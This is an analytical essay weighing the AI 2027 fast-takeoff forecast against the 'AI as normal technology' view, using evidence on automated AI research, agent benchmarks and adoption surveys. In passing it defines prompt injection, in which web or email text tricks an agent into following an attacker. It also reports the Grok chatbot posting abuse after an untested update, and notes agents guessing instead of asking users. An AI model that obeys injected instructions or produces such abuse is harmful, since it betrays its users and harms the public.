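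The outcome depends on a quantity called r, the number of times an AI's research ability doubles each time the total effort put into it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds they drew on, put it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, thought it was probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and for computing power to run experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the lower estimates mostly measure how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results, and so miss abilities that older algorithms would never have reached with any amount of computing power.

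In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. The AI Futures Project published a new model that month, which replaced this forecast too.

### When people still do part of the work

How much AI speeds up research depends on whether it does all of the work or only most of it. In an example with invented numbers, AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, and people do the other 20 percent at the old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days of AI work and 20 days of human work, or 28 days in total, so research runs about 3.6 times faster.

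| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 percent | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If people still do a fifth of the work, even an infinitely fast AI can make research only five times faster. Once AI does all the work, that limit disappears, and making the AI faster speeds up research by the same factor. A company could therefore see moderate gains from automating most of its research, then much larger ones as it automates the last few percent.

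Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and critics have used it against the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that these critics treat research as a fixed list of tasks. They argue that an AI with extraordinary research taste could more than double the pace of progress, even if each experiment took as long as before, because it would choose much better experiments. They guess that the best possible AI could be at least a thousand times better than top researchers at choosing experiments.

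The answer's arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion now depends mostly on that guess. Automating every human task does not remove the time that experiments spend running on chips. If the remaining 20 percent in the example were computer time rather than human time, full automation would still leave the speedup capped at five times, unless the AI found ways to learn much more from each run.

### The normal-technology replies

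Narayanan and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement only a few paragraphs in *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expected automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

Alexander agreed and said his group expected this too. In his reply for AI Futures Project, he wrote that the curves in their model are completely continuous but grow very fast. He added that no point on Mount Everest is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". He is right that gradual automation is compatible with a fast takeoff. In the takeoff forecast, the multiplier climbs from 5 to 2,000 without a jump.

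Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI researchers herd around popular ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they doubt that the field's central ideas change any faster. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. If so, AI systems that produced far more research of the usual kind might make it harder for the field to change direction. Alexander granted that conformity could slow AI research, as it could anything else.

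How much herding matters depends on how far the popular ideas can go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Herding hardly delays a superhuman AI researcher if that kind of work is enough to build one, but it could cause a long delay if a new idea is needed.

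Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on a third argument, which they made in the September 2025 guide published in AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Alexander had already argued in his reply that AI companies face few such obstacles in their own work, since they are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. He thought that once they had superintelligence, it could help them overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. His first point is a good answer about how fast the companies would adopt their own tools, but his second assumes that superintelligence arrives before the bottlenecks slow AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this, partly because they think AI needs to learn from real-world experience, which is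 slow to acquire.

They also wrote in the guide that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it, which fits awkwardly with their statement that self-improvement is not a crux for them. If external bottlenecks would hold in any case, achieving it should not much change the odds that they are wrong.

### Narayanan's keynote

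Narayanan gave a fuller answer in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published in edited form as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the normal-technology framework was correct unless and until there was a discontinuity, possibly from recursive self-improvement, and explained why he was not very worried about that possibility.

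He asked the audience to suppose that, within a year, a company announced that its AI had built its own successor. This could mean that a language model had proposed many small changes to the design or the training data, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Narayanan called this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the settings researchers choose before training a model, and noted that programs have long done similar things. It could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI systems. He thought these were very different achievements, and that people who talk about self-improvement rarely make clear which they mean.

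He expected the near-term version to improve mainly what a computer can check, such as a model's speed and efficiency. AI is still much better at tasks with checkable results, and creativity is very hard to check. Narayanan suggested that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, which is why they can sleep on it and do better the next day. He suggested that current AI systems cannot do this. He presented these ideas about creativity as hypotheses that still need testing.

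He also said that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence don't imply one another, though people often treat them as one chain. For example, superintelligence might not be enough to cure cancer, because the hard part of developing a treatment is clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

The cancer example is weaker than the rest of the argument. It shows that superintelligence might take a long time to produce cures, but a company could still build an AI that surpassed people at cognitive work while clinical trials were running.

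Kokotajlo and Lifland had already considered his point about checkable tasks. They gave a 30 percent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem, partly because it is much easier to tell whether code passes its tests than whether research contributes to its field. They guessed that people would need about five years to solve such a problem without AI help, and perhaps as many as 15. The speed-ups they expected from AI would cut five years to six months and 15 years to a year and a half. But those speed-ups are averages over all AI research. If a superhuman coder is little help in teaching an AI to judge research, solving that problem would still take close to five years.

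### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Most of the 2026 evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies doing it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

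All of these figures are self-reported, and none measures the overall speed of research. In the takeoff forecast, a hundredfold gain in coding makes research only five times faster, so a fourfold gain in people's output should make research much less than four times faster.

Anthropic also ran tests that are closer to research itself:

- **Making training code faster.** Each new model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI, without failing a set of correctness checks. The average result rose from about 3 times faster in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.
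- **Running a safety project.** Anthropic asked AI agents whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
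- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview managed 64 percent in April 2026. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, was the judge.

The two largest gains came on problems where people had defined the score in advance, and Narayanan expects AI to do well on such problems. Only the last of the three tests was aimed at research taste. The rise from 51 to 64 percent on that test in five months gives the forecasters some support, though a model from the same family did the judging. The 64 percent itself does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because every example is one in which the researcher chose badly.

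Anthropic acknowledges that today's methods may never produce good research taste. It argues that the acceleration would still compound, because people would only choose directions, a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. But if choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and people keep doing it at the old speed, research can become at most 20 times faster. That would be a very large change, but the forecasters' case depends on removing this limit.

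### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how strong the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

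Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1. Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent:

1. how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale, and on that scale the third number is about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own gains that each point has added about 9 percent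 since coding agents came into use.

Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15 percent, seven points nearly triple it, so the next tripling of efficiency takes about as long as the last. If each point raises it by 9 percent, productivity does not quite double, and each tripling of efficiency takes longer than the one before unless the company adds people or chips.

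Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though they add that the 9 percent has been rising and that the acceleration could become self-sustaining in the near future. The result is also sensitive to its inputs. They list one estimate, by Ho, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the first number doubles to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which the current 9 percent already exceeds. A revision in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the threshold is above 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish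 how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Neither side can claim support from the estimates without those figures.

It is also unclear how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure whether labour can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. If it cannot, adding millions of automated researchers to a company would mostly lengthen the wait to run experiments on its chips.

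Even if AI began to accelerate AI research, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use a lot of resources, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process becomes more efficient, the other comes to account for nearly all the resources used, and further gains on the first hardly matter. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become only twice as fast.

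Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, perhaps because data for other work is scarce. Narayanan predicts something similar for tasks that a computer can check, although Cunningham and colleagues think the gains might eventually spill over. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much more spillover. They guessed that extending a superintelligent AI researcher's ability to every other cognitive task would take a jump only about half as big as the one from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one, since many of its skills would carry over. If that guess is badly wrong, a company could automate AI research completely and still not have superintelligence.

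## Whether the need for real-world experience limits AI progress

Even an AI that surpassed people at AI research might be slow to master other work, because it would have to learn much of that work by doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will let AI practise in the real world only as fast as they can tolerate its mistakes. They call this the external world's speed limit on AI.

### AlphaZero and self-driving cars

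Narayanan and Kapoor picture computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, a programmer supplies examples instead of working out the rules. They agree that the higher rungs have made some applications, such as translation, almost trivial to build. Their other example is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting with little more than the rules. After three hours of training, it was better than any human player, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

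Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. But this has taken more than two decades because developers have to expand each round of driving cautiously when a car's mistake can kill someone.

Faster computers don't help much with developing self-driving cars, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer lets each version of its software drive ten times as many miles as the last, and needs a year to drive them and study the results. Getting from a thousand miles to a billion takes six more rounds, or six years. AlphaZero, by contrast, could play as many games of chess as its chips allowed, because losing to itself did no harm.

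Narayanan and Kapoor consider the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what an AI can do and what people can depend on it to do, a major barrier to useful AI agents. Booking the wrong flight is far less serious than crashing a car, but the mistake is still too expensive for an agent to learn by making it thousands of times.

Much of an organisation's knowledge is also tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company, and companies may not want to share sensitive records. To learn things nobody knows yet, such as the effects of a new drug or an economic policy, AI would probably need experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and they think societies shouldn't.

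AI as Normal Technology adds that products need a lot of ordinary engineering. Social media recommendation systems use general learning methods, but people still had to write about a million lines of code around them. This example has weakened more than the others, now that AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic.

### Alexander's teenage drivers

In his rebuttal for AI Futures Project, Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive within months, practising only occasionally, and he thought some could drive tolerably after as little as ten to twenty hours. He concluded that any speed limit on learning from real-world experience must be very high. He thinks AI takes so much longer to learn to drive because of its poor data efficiency, meaning that it learns less from each example.

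Alexander reads the argument about slow feedback loops as an assumption that AI will never become more data-efficient than it is now, or at least never more data-efficient than people. He sees no reason to assume either. People differ in data efficiency by orders of magnitude, so he doubts that the human level is a natural limit. He applies the same reasoning to knowledge of society, and points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day from which a sufficiently efficient learner might learn something useful.

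The comparison with teenagers omits the years they spent learning to judge distances, control their bodies and predict what other people will do before their ten hours at the wheel. Evolution may also have supplied part of that ability. If teenagers learned these skills, an AI might learn them too, from video, simulation or other tasks, and then also need only a little practice on the road. If the skills are partly inherited, an AI may need far more data to reach the same starting point. The example of teenagers shows that a well-prepared learner needs little dangerous practice, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to prepare an AI that well.

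Data efficiency also shortens learning more than testing. To be 95 percent confident that a car causes serious crashes less than once per million miles, a developer must drive it about three million miles without one, however quickly the software learned. Teenagers can get a licence after a short test partly because society has long experience of drivers like them. Alexander's answer is therefore strongest for work where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, which includes much of AI research, and weakest for work where they are rare and serious.

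### What Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what would happen if training on games, code and simulations carried over well to messier tasks. For example, she suggested that an AI that had practised on video games ten million times might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that this was the thing to watch for, and that it would count against his thesis if skills generalised from games to open-ended tasks or if someone built truly convincing simulations.

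Narayanan and Cotra explained AI's unreliability differently. Narayanan stressed the consequences of errors. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because the report-writing tools don't take consequential actions in the world. Cotra suspected that AI lacked one or two particular abilities, especially noticing its own mistakes and learning from little data. She thought that once those abilities reached human level, AI might become reliable without enormous amounts of data for each job. Narayanan thought reliability would most likely take a long time, but he granted that it could come quickly.

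He was also unsure that better reasoning would make up for a poor understanding of context. He liked to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it go first, so he won every time. When he asked one model why he was so good, it suggested that he could read robot minds. Its answer missed that the game depends on both players moving at once. The newer o3-mini's answer recognized that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but was still confused about taking turns.

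Cotra worried most that companies would use AI mainly for their own research, aiming for recursive self-improvement. They would not bother to build a great personal assistant, because that was hard at the time and would be much easier after an explosion in capabilities. People outside the companies might then encounter a very flexible AI with little warning. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning had to happen through deployment. He expected the effect on the rest of the world to be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies. Cotra said the biggest difference between their worldviews was how quickly, and with how little warning, the risks might emerge.

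Narayanan was unusually specific about what would move him:

| Observation | How he would treat it |
|---|---|
| AI learns a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in the laboratory | The most convincing kind of experiment |
| An agent is reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing" |
| AI companies quickly let AI run teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money | Very strong evidence that would substantially change his views |
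| A model learns a new language from a phrasebook as well as if it had extensive training data | Fairly strong evidence that AI can learn from little data |
| A general personal assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | Would significantly change his evaluation |

Cotra hoped that AI would need vast amounts of data for every job, because its harms would then appear first in smaller forms that people could learn to handle. She also agreed with Narayanan that more openness about how AI companies use their own systems would help show whether her fears were justified.

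### The personal-assistant test

The last observation in the table is the easiest for outsiders to check. Cotra described an assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He replied that when GPT-4 came out, people expected such agents within a week, but then ran into about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which text in a web page or email tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. If developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

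Assistants could soon do the errands on Cotra's list, at least some of the time. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, came out in November 2025. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people using it to send emails, manage calendars, and book and check into flights. But such agents are some way from being assistants that an ordinary person can switch on and trust. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that they were growing popular particularly with developers and IT workers, and that their access to files and accounts was creating new security problems for organisations.

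The best measurements come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an AI agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find the correct amounts in receipts and bank records, look up employee details in an old report, and revise its plan when a new email arrives. It should also notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it.

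Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the benchmark produces two very different scores. Full completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average credit per task for checkpoints passed. If every task had 27 equal checkpoints, an agent that missed one on each task would have a partial score of 96 percent and a full-completion score of zero.

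OpenAI's launch figure for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6 percent, is a partial score. The compilation in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* shows how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
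| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | None listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, its developer |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The benchmark's authors changed the tasks and grading in August, after the Opus 4.8 result, and Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. OpenAI used only the 82 of 108 tasks that work offline, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Scores also vary by tester. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, measured 31.4 percent full completion for Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic's table gives 39.6 percent, according to Vellum.

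Full completion is the better measure for Narayanan's test because reliability was one of the main barriers he identified. Even in the best result, more than half the tasks were unfinished or wrong. But most of these tasks are much harder than booking a flight. On the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 83.5 percent of the time. That is impressive, but an assistant that got about one errand in six wrong would still need supervision.

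Progress on time and cost looks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task in simulations, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the benchmark's own tests, while Simular, a company that co-authored the benchmark, reports $15.70 per task for its own agent, which fully completed 28 percent of tasks. Cotra had imagined a reliable agent that was too slow and expensive, but developers have so far produced something closer to a fast, cheap agent that is unreliable. OpenAI also showed reporters a video of a person running a computer by voice, which Fortune (2026) called "seamless, albeit staged".

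The way agents fail gives Cotra's diagnosis some support. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checking their work. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. If self-correction is the missing ability, one advance could improve many applications at once. The benchmark can't show whether developers could teach self-correction in a laboratory or would need years of real use.

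The closest Narayanan has come to a later verdict is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured reliability separately from average success. Its measures covered whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does.

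One measure from Rabanser and colleagues gives an agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task a consistency score of (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, because the measure is designed to ignore skill. Across 24 months of model releases, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper first appeared in February 2026, so it probably misses the newest models, and two of its authors have a thesis to defend. Still, its measures are more directly relevant to the personal-assistant test than a success rate is.

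Narayanan still defended the normal-technology framework in his July 2026 keynote, so he had presumably not yet seen the assistant that would change his mind. His position was reasonable on the evidence up to early autumn, though full-completion scores were rising quickly and the year was not over. But a failed test would do little to refute Cotra. She fears a future in which companies neglect personal assistants while they automate their own research, so she would also expect a mediocre assistant.

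## How fast AI spreads once it exists

After developers make an AI reliable enough for a job, people still have to start using it and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. The AI 2027 forecasters expect it to happen much faster, and they think their scenario requires only a few kinds of organisation to adopt AI.

### The evidence for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with decisions in which mistakes are serious. In earlier research they collected about 50 applications in which an organisation predicts a person's future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and acts on the prediction. Most of these tools use decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a small set of hand-picked facts. Few use more complex machine learning, and none use transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

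AI as Normal Technology attributes much of the lag in AI adoption to safety, because a complex model can fail in ways that its developers don't catch in testing. Its example is a tool from the health software company Epic that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input is an excellent clue in old patient records, because the doctor was already treating the sepsis, but it doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed anything yet.

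Regulators also require caution. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in the United States, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that habits and organisations will slow AI's spread in less dangerous work, as they did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electrification hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to hire, train and manage people differently, which they could learn to do only by experimenting.

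### What the 2024 survey measured

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) in August 2024. They argue that the effect of this use was much smaller than it seems.

The figure comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), an online survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64. Of those with jobs, 28 percent said they used generative AI for work, and about 24 percent had done so in the previous week. Bick and colleagues asked how many days they had used it and how long they had used it on those days (up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or longer).

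Such broad answers leave a lot of room. Someone who worked five days, used AI on some of them and chose the middle option might have used it for 15 minutes in total, or for 59 minutes on each of four days, which is nearly four hours. Bick and colleagues added up the lowest possible amounts and then the highest. They concluded that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours in the United States. They then multiplied this by 25 percent, roughly the median productivity gain in five studies of tasks such as writing, customer support and programming. The time in minutes follows for a 40-hour week:

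| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours that AI assisted | 0.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| The same in a 40-hour week | 12 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Gain in labour productivity, at 25 percent | 0.125 percent | 0.875 percent |
| Time saved in a 40-hour week | 3 minutes | 21 minutes |

The bottom row shows the average time saved across all workers, including the three quarters who had not used AI that week. The average among users alone is about 12 to 87 minutes.

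Bick and colleagues called the productivity estimate "extremely speculative", partly because people probably use AI first where it helps most. They later asked users how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. In the version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that *Management Science* published in 2026, the time saved in late 2024 amounts to 1.4 percent of all work hours, or 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. Their estimate of the share of work hours that AI assisted also rose, to between 1 and 5 percent in a revised draft and between 1 and 7 percent in the published version.

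Narayanan and Kapoor therefore probably quoted figures that were too low, though people answering the direct question have to guess how long the work would otherwise have taken. Half an hour a week is still a small effect for a technology that 40 percent of adults had tried, so the correction barely weakens their argument.

They were also unimpressed by the survey's best-known finding, that generative AI was spreading faster than the personal computer had. About 40 percent of adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, while only 20 percent used a computer three years after the IBM PC's. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the comparison doesn't account for how much people use each technology, and that a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free. The 2024 data partly support them, because most of AI's lead came from use outside work. At work the rates were closer, at 28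 percent for AI after two years and 25 percent for computers after three. The published version, with revised figures, puts AI ahead at work too.

### Alexander on the boldest adopters

In his rebuttal for the AI Futures Project, Alexander argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, but that the boldest users will determine how fast it spreads. In the 2010s, even a bold hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computer systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anybody.

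Alexander, a doctor, wrote that he and a growing number of his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether they have missed anything. He cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. He added that the public mostly hears about lawyers using AI when one of them cites a case that the AI invented. In a survey of programmers, 62 percent already used AI to help write code.

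Alexander also cited Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. By his account, its developer released an untested update in the summer of 2025, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and spent hours posting abuse, including graphic descriptions of rape. The developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people kept treating it as a source of facts after it returned. Alexander asked how this could happen if fear of small inaccuracies makes technology take decades to spread.

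The Grok episode is weaker evidence about how fast AI spreads than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described two similar embarrassing releases: an early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, and a Google image generator that its developers had apparently never tested on historical figures. They noted that neither was a highly consequential use. A company can release a careless update overnight when no regulator has to approve it, but that is little evidence of how soon a hospital would let AI prescribe drugs.

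Alexander's point about doctors and lawyers is much stronger. The list of 50 applications contains only formal systems for making decisions, so it could not have included a doctor using a chatbot on her phone. But informal use leaves the doctor responsible for the decision, and it may spread quickly for that reason.

Bick and colleagues' findings partly support his claim that people adopt AI without waiting for institutions. They compared their results with a Census Bureau survey in which only 5.4 percent of firms used AI in February 2024, and concluded that people were using it even in firms that had not officially adopted it. However, 83 percent of workers whose employer encouraged AI used it, compared with 7 percent of those who reported no encouragement. About 27 percent of workers were encouraged, so this group made up roughly four fifths of those using AI at work. Some employers may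 have encouraged AI only after their workers began using it, but most of these workers were not going against their employers' wishes.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, had used law to argue that AI can do well on a profession's exam without changing the profession much. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which rewards the recall of legal knowledge. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good filing looks like. In the guide they added that lawyers compete so hard that time saved with AI can lead to an arms race instead of better results for society. If so, even 79 percent adoption might change little.

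### The adopters AI 2027 needs

Alexander also argued that most of these figures are irrelevant to *AI 2027*, because the scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. Hospitals and law firms could wait decades to adopt AI without delaying the takeoff.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies use their own products heavily. Alexander cited a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor leave the military out of their essay, but Alexander pointed to contracts worth $800 million that the Defense Department had just signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In AI 2027, this doesn't happen until late 2026.

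He also objected to measuring AI's importance by hours of use, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. On the day *AI 2027* came out, several news outlets reported that the White House might have used AI to work out its new tariffs. They based this on the fact that four popular chatbots recommended much the same odd formula. The government denied it. If the story were true, a single conversation with a chatbot would have affected the world economy.

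Alexander is right that the number of hours is a poor guide to influence, although his main example remains unproven. A contract shows only that the military intends to use AI. The argument about three adopters considerably strengthens the forecasters' account of takeoff against the objection that AI will spread slowly, but it covers only part of their scenario. *AI 2027* also has the economy transformed in 2028, which requires factories, builders and shops to change. Alexander acknowledges that industry has more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but he expects AI to help overcome them.

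### The reply that deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology that people who see rapid adoption are often looking at deployment. They argued that the relevant measure is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. They argued that the comparison was misleading because social networks are of little use until other people join, Netflix required a subscription, and Spotify was initially invitation-only. They added that two months is too short for anybody to have reorganised their work. ChatGPT also apparently took another year to get from 100 to 200 million users, which they took as a sign that the early rush had ended. But growth later sped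 up, and OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*.

Their most striking statistic was that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI had added such models. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. The figure probably comes from an August 2025 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. As quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Altman gave that figure for free users only. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, 7 percent used the thinking models each day.

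Altman also reported that once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, daily use of reasoning models rose to 7 percent of free users and 24 percent of Plus users. Most people had evidently not been using the menu to choose a model, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product change. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a good model is not yet a good product, but it shows that some barriers that look like slow human habits can disappear in days.

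### What the surveys of doctors asked

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that most work is routine even in high-risk fields, so the share of doctors who use AI is a poor measure of risk. In American Medical Association surveys they cited, the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. They thought even this use was sensible, because an unreliable AI can still be good at spotting errors.

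The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed practising doctors in August 2023 and November 2024 (*Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 2025). The share using any AI rose from 38 to 66 percent between the two surveys, according to Henry's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (2025). That includes doctors who use AI for billing codes, visit notes or translation. The AMA asked which uses doctors "currently incorporate" into their practice, and the relevant option was "assistive diagnosis", which could also cover software other than chatbots.

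A doctor who has sometimes consulted ChatGPT about a treatment could count toward Alexander's 76 percent without ticking that option. Alexander doesn't give the survey question or the number of respondents for his figures on doctors and lawyers, so it's hard to tell whether they use AI habitually or only experiment with it occasionally. The AMA figures are better evidence of routine use.

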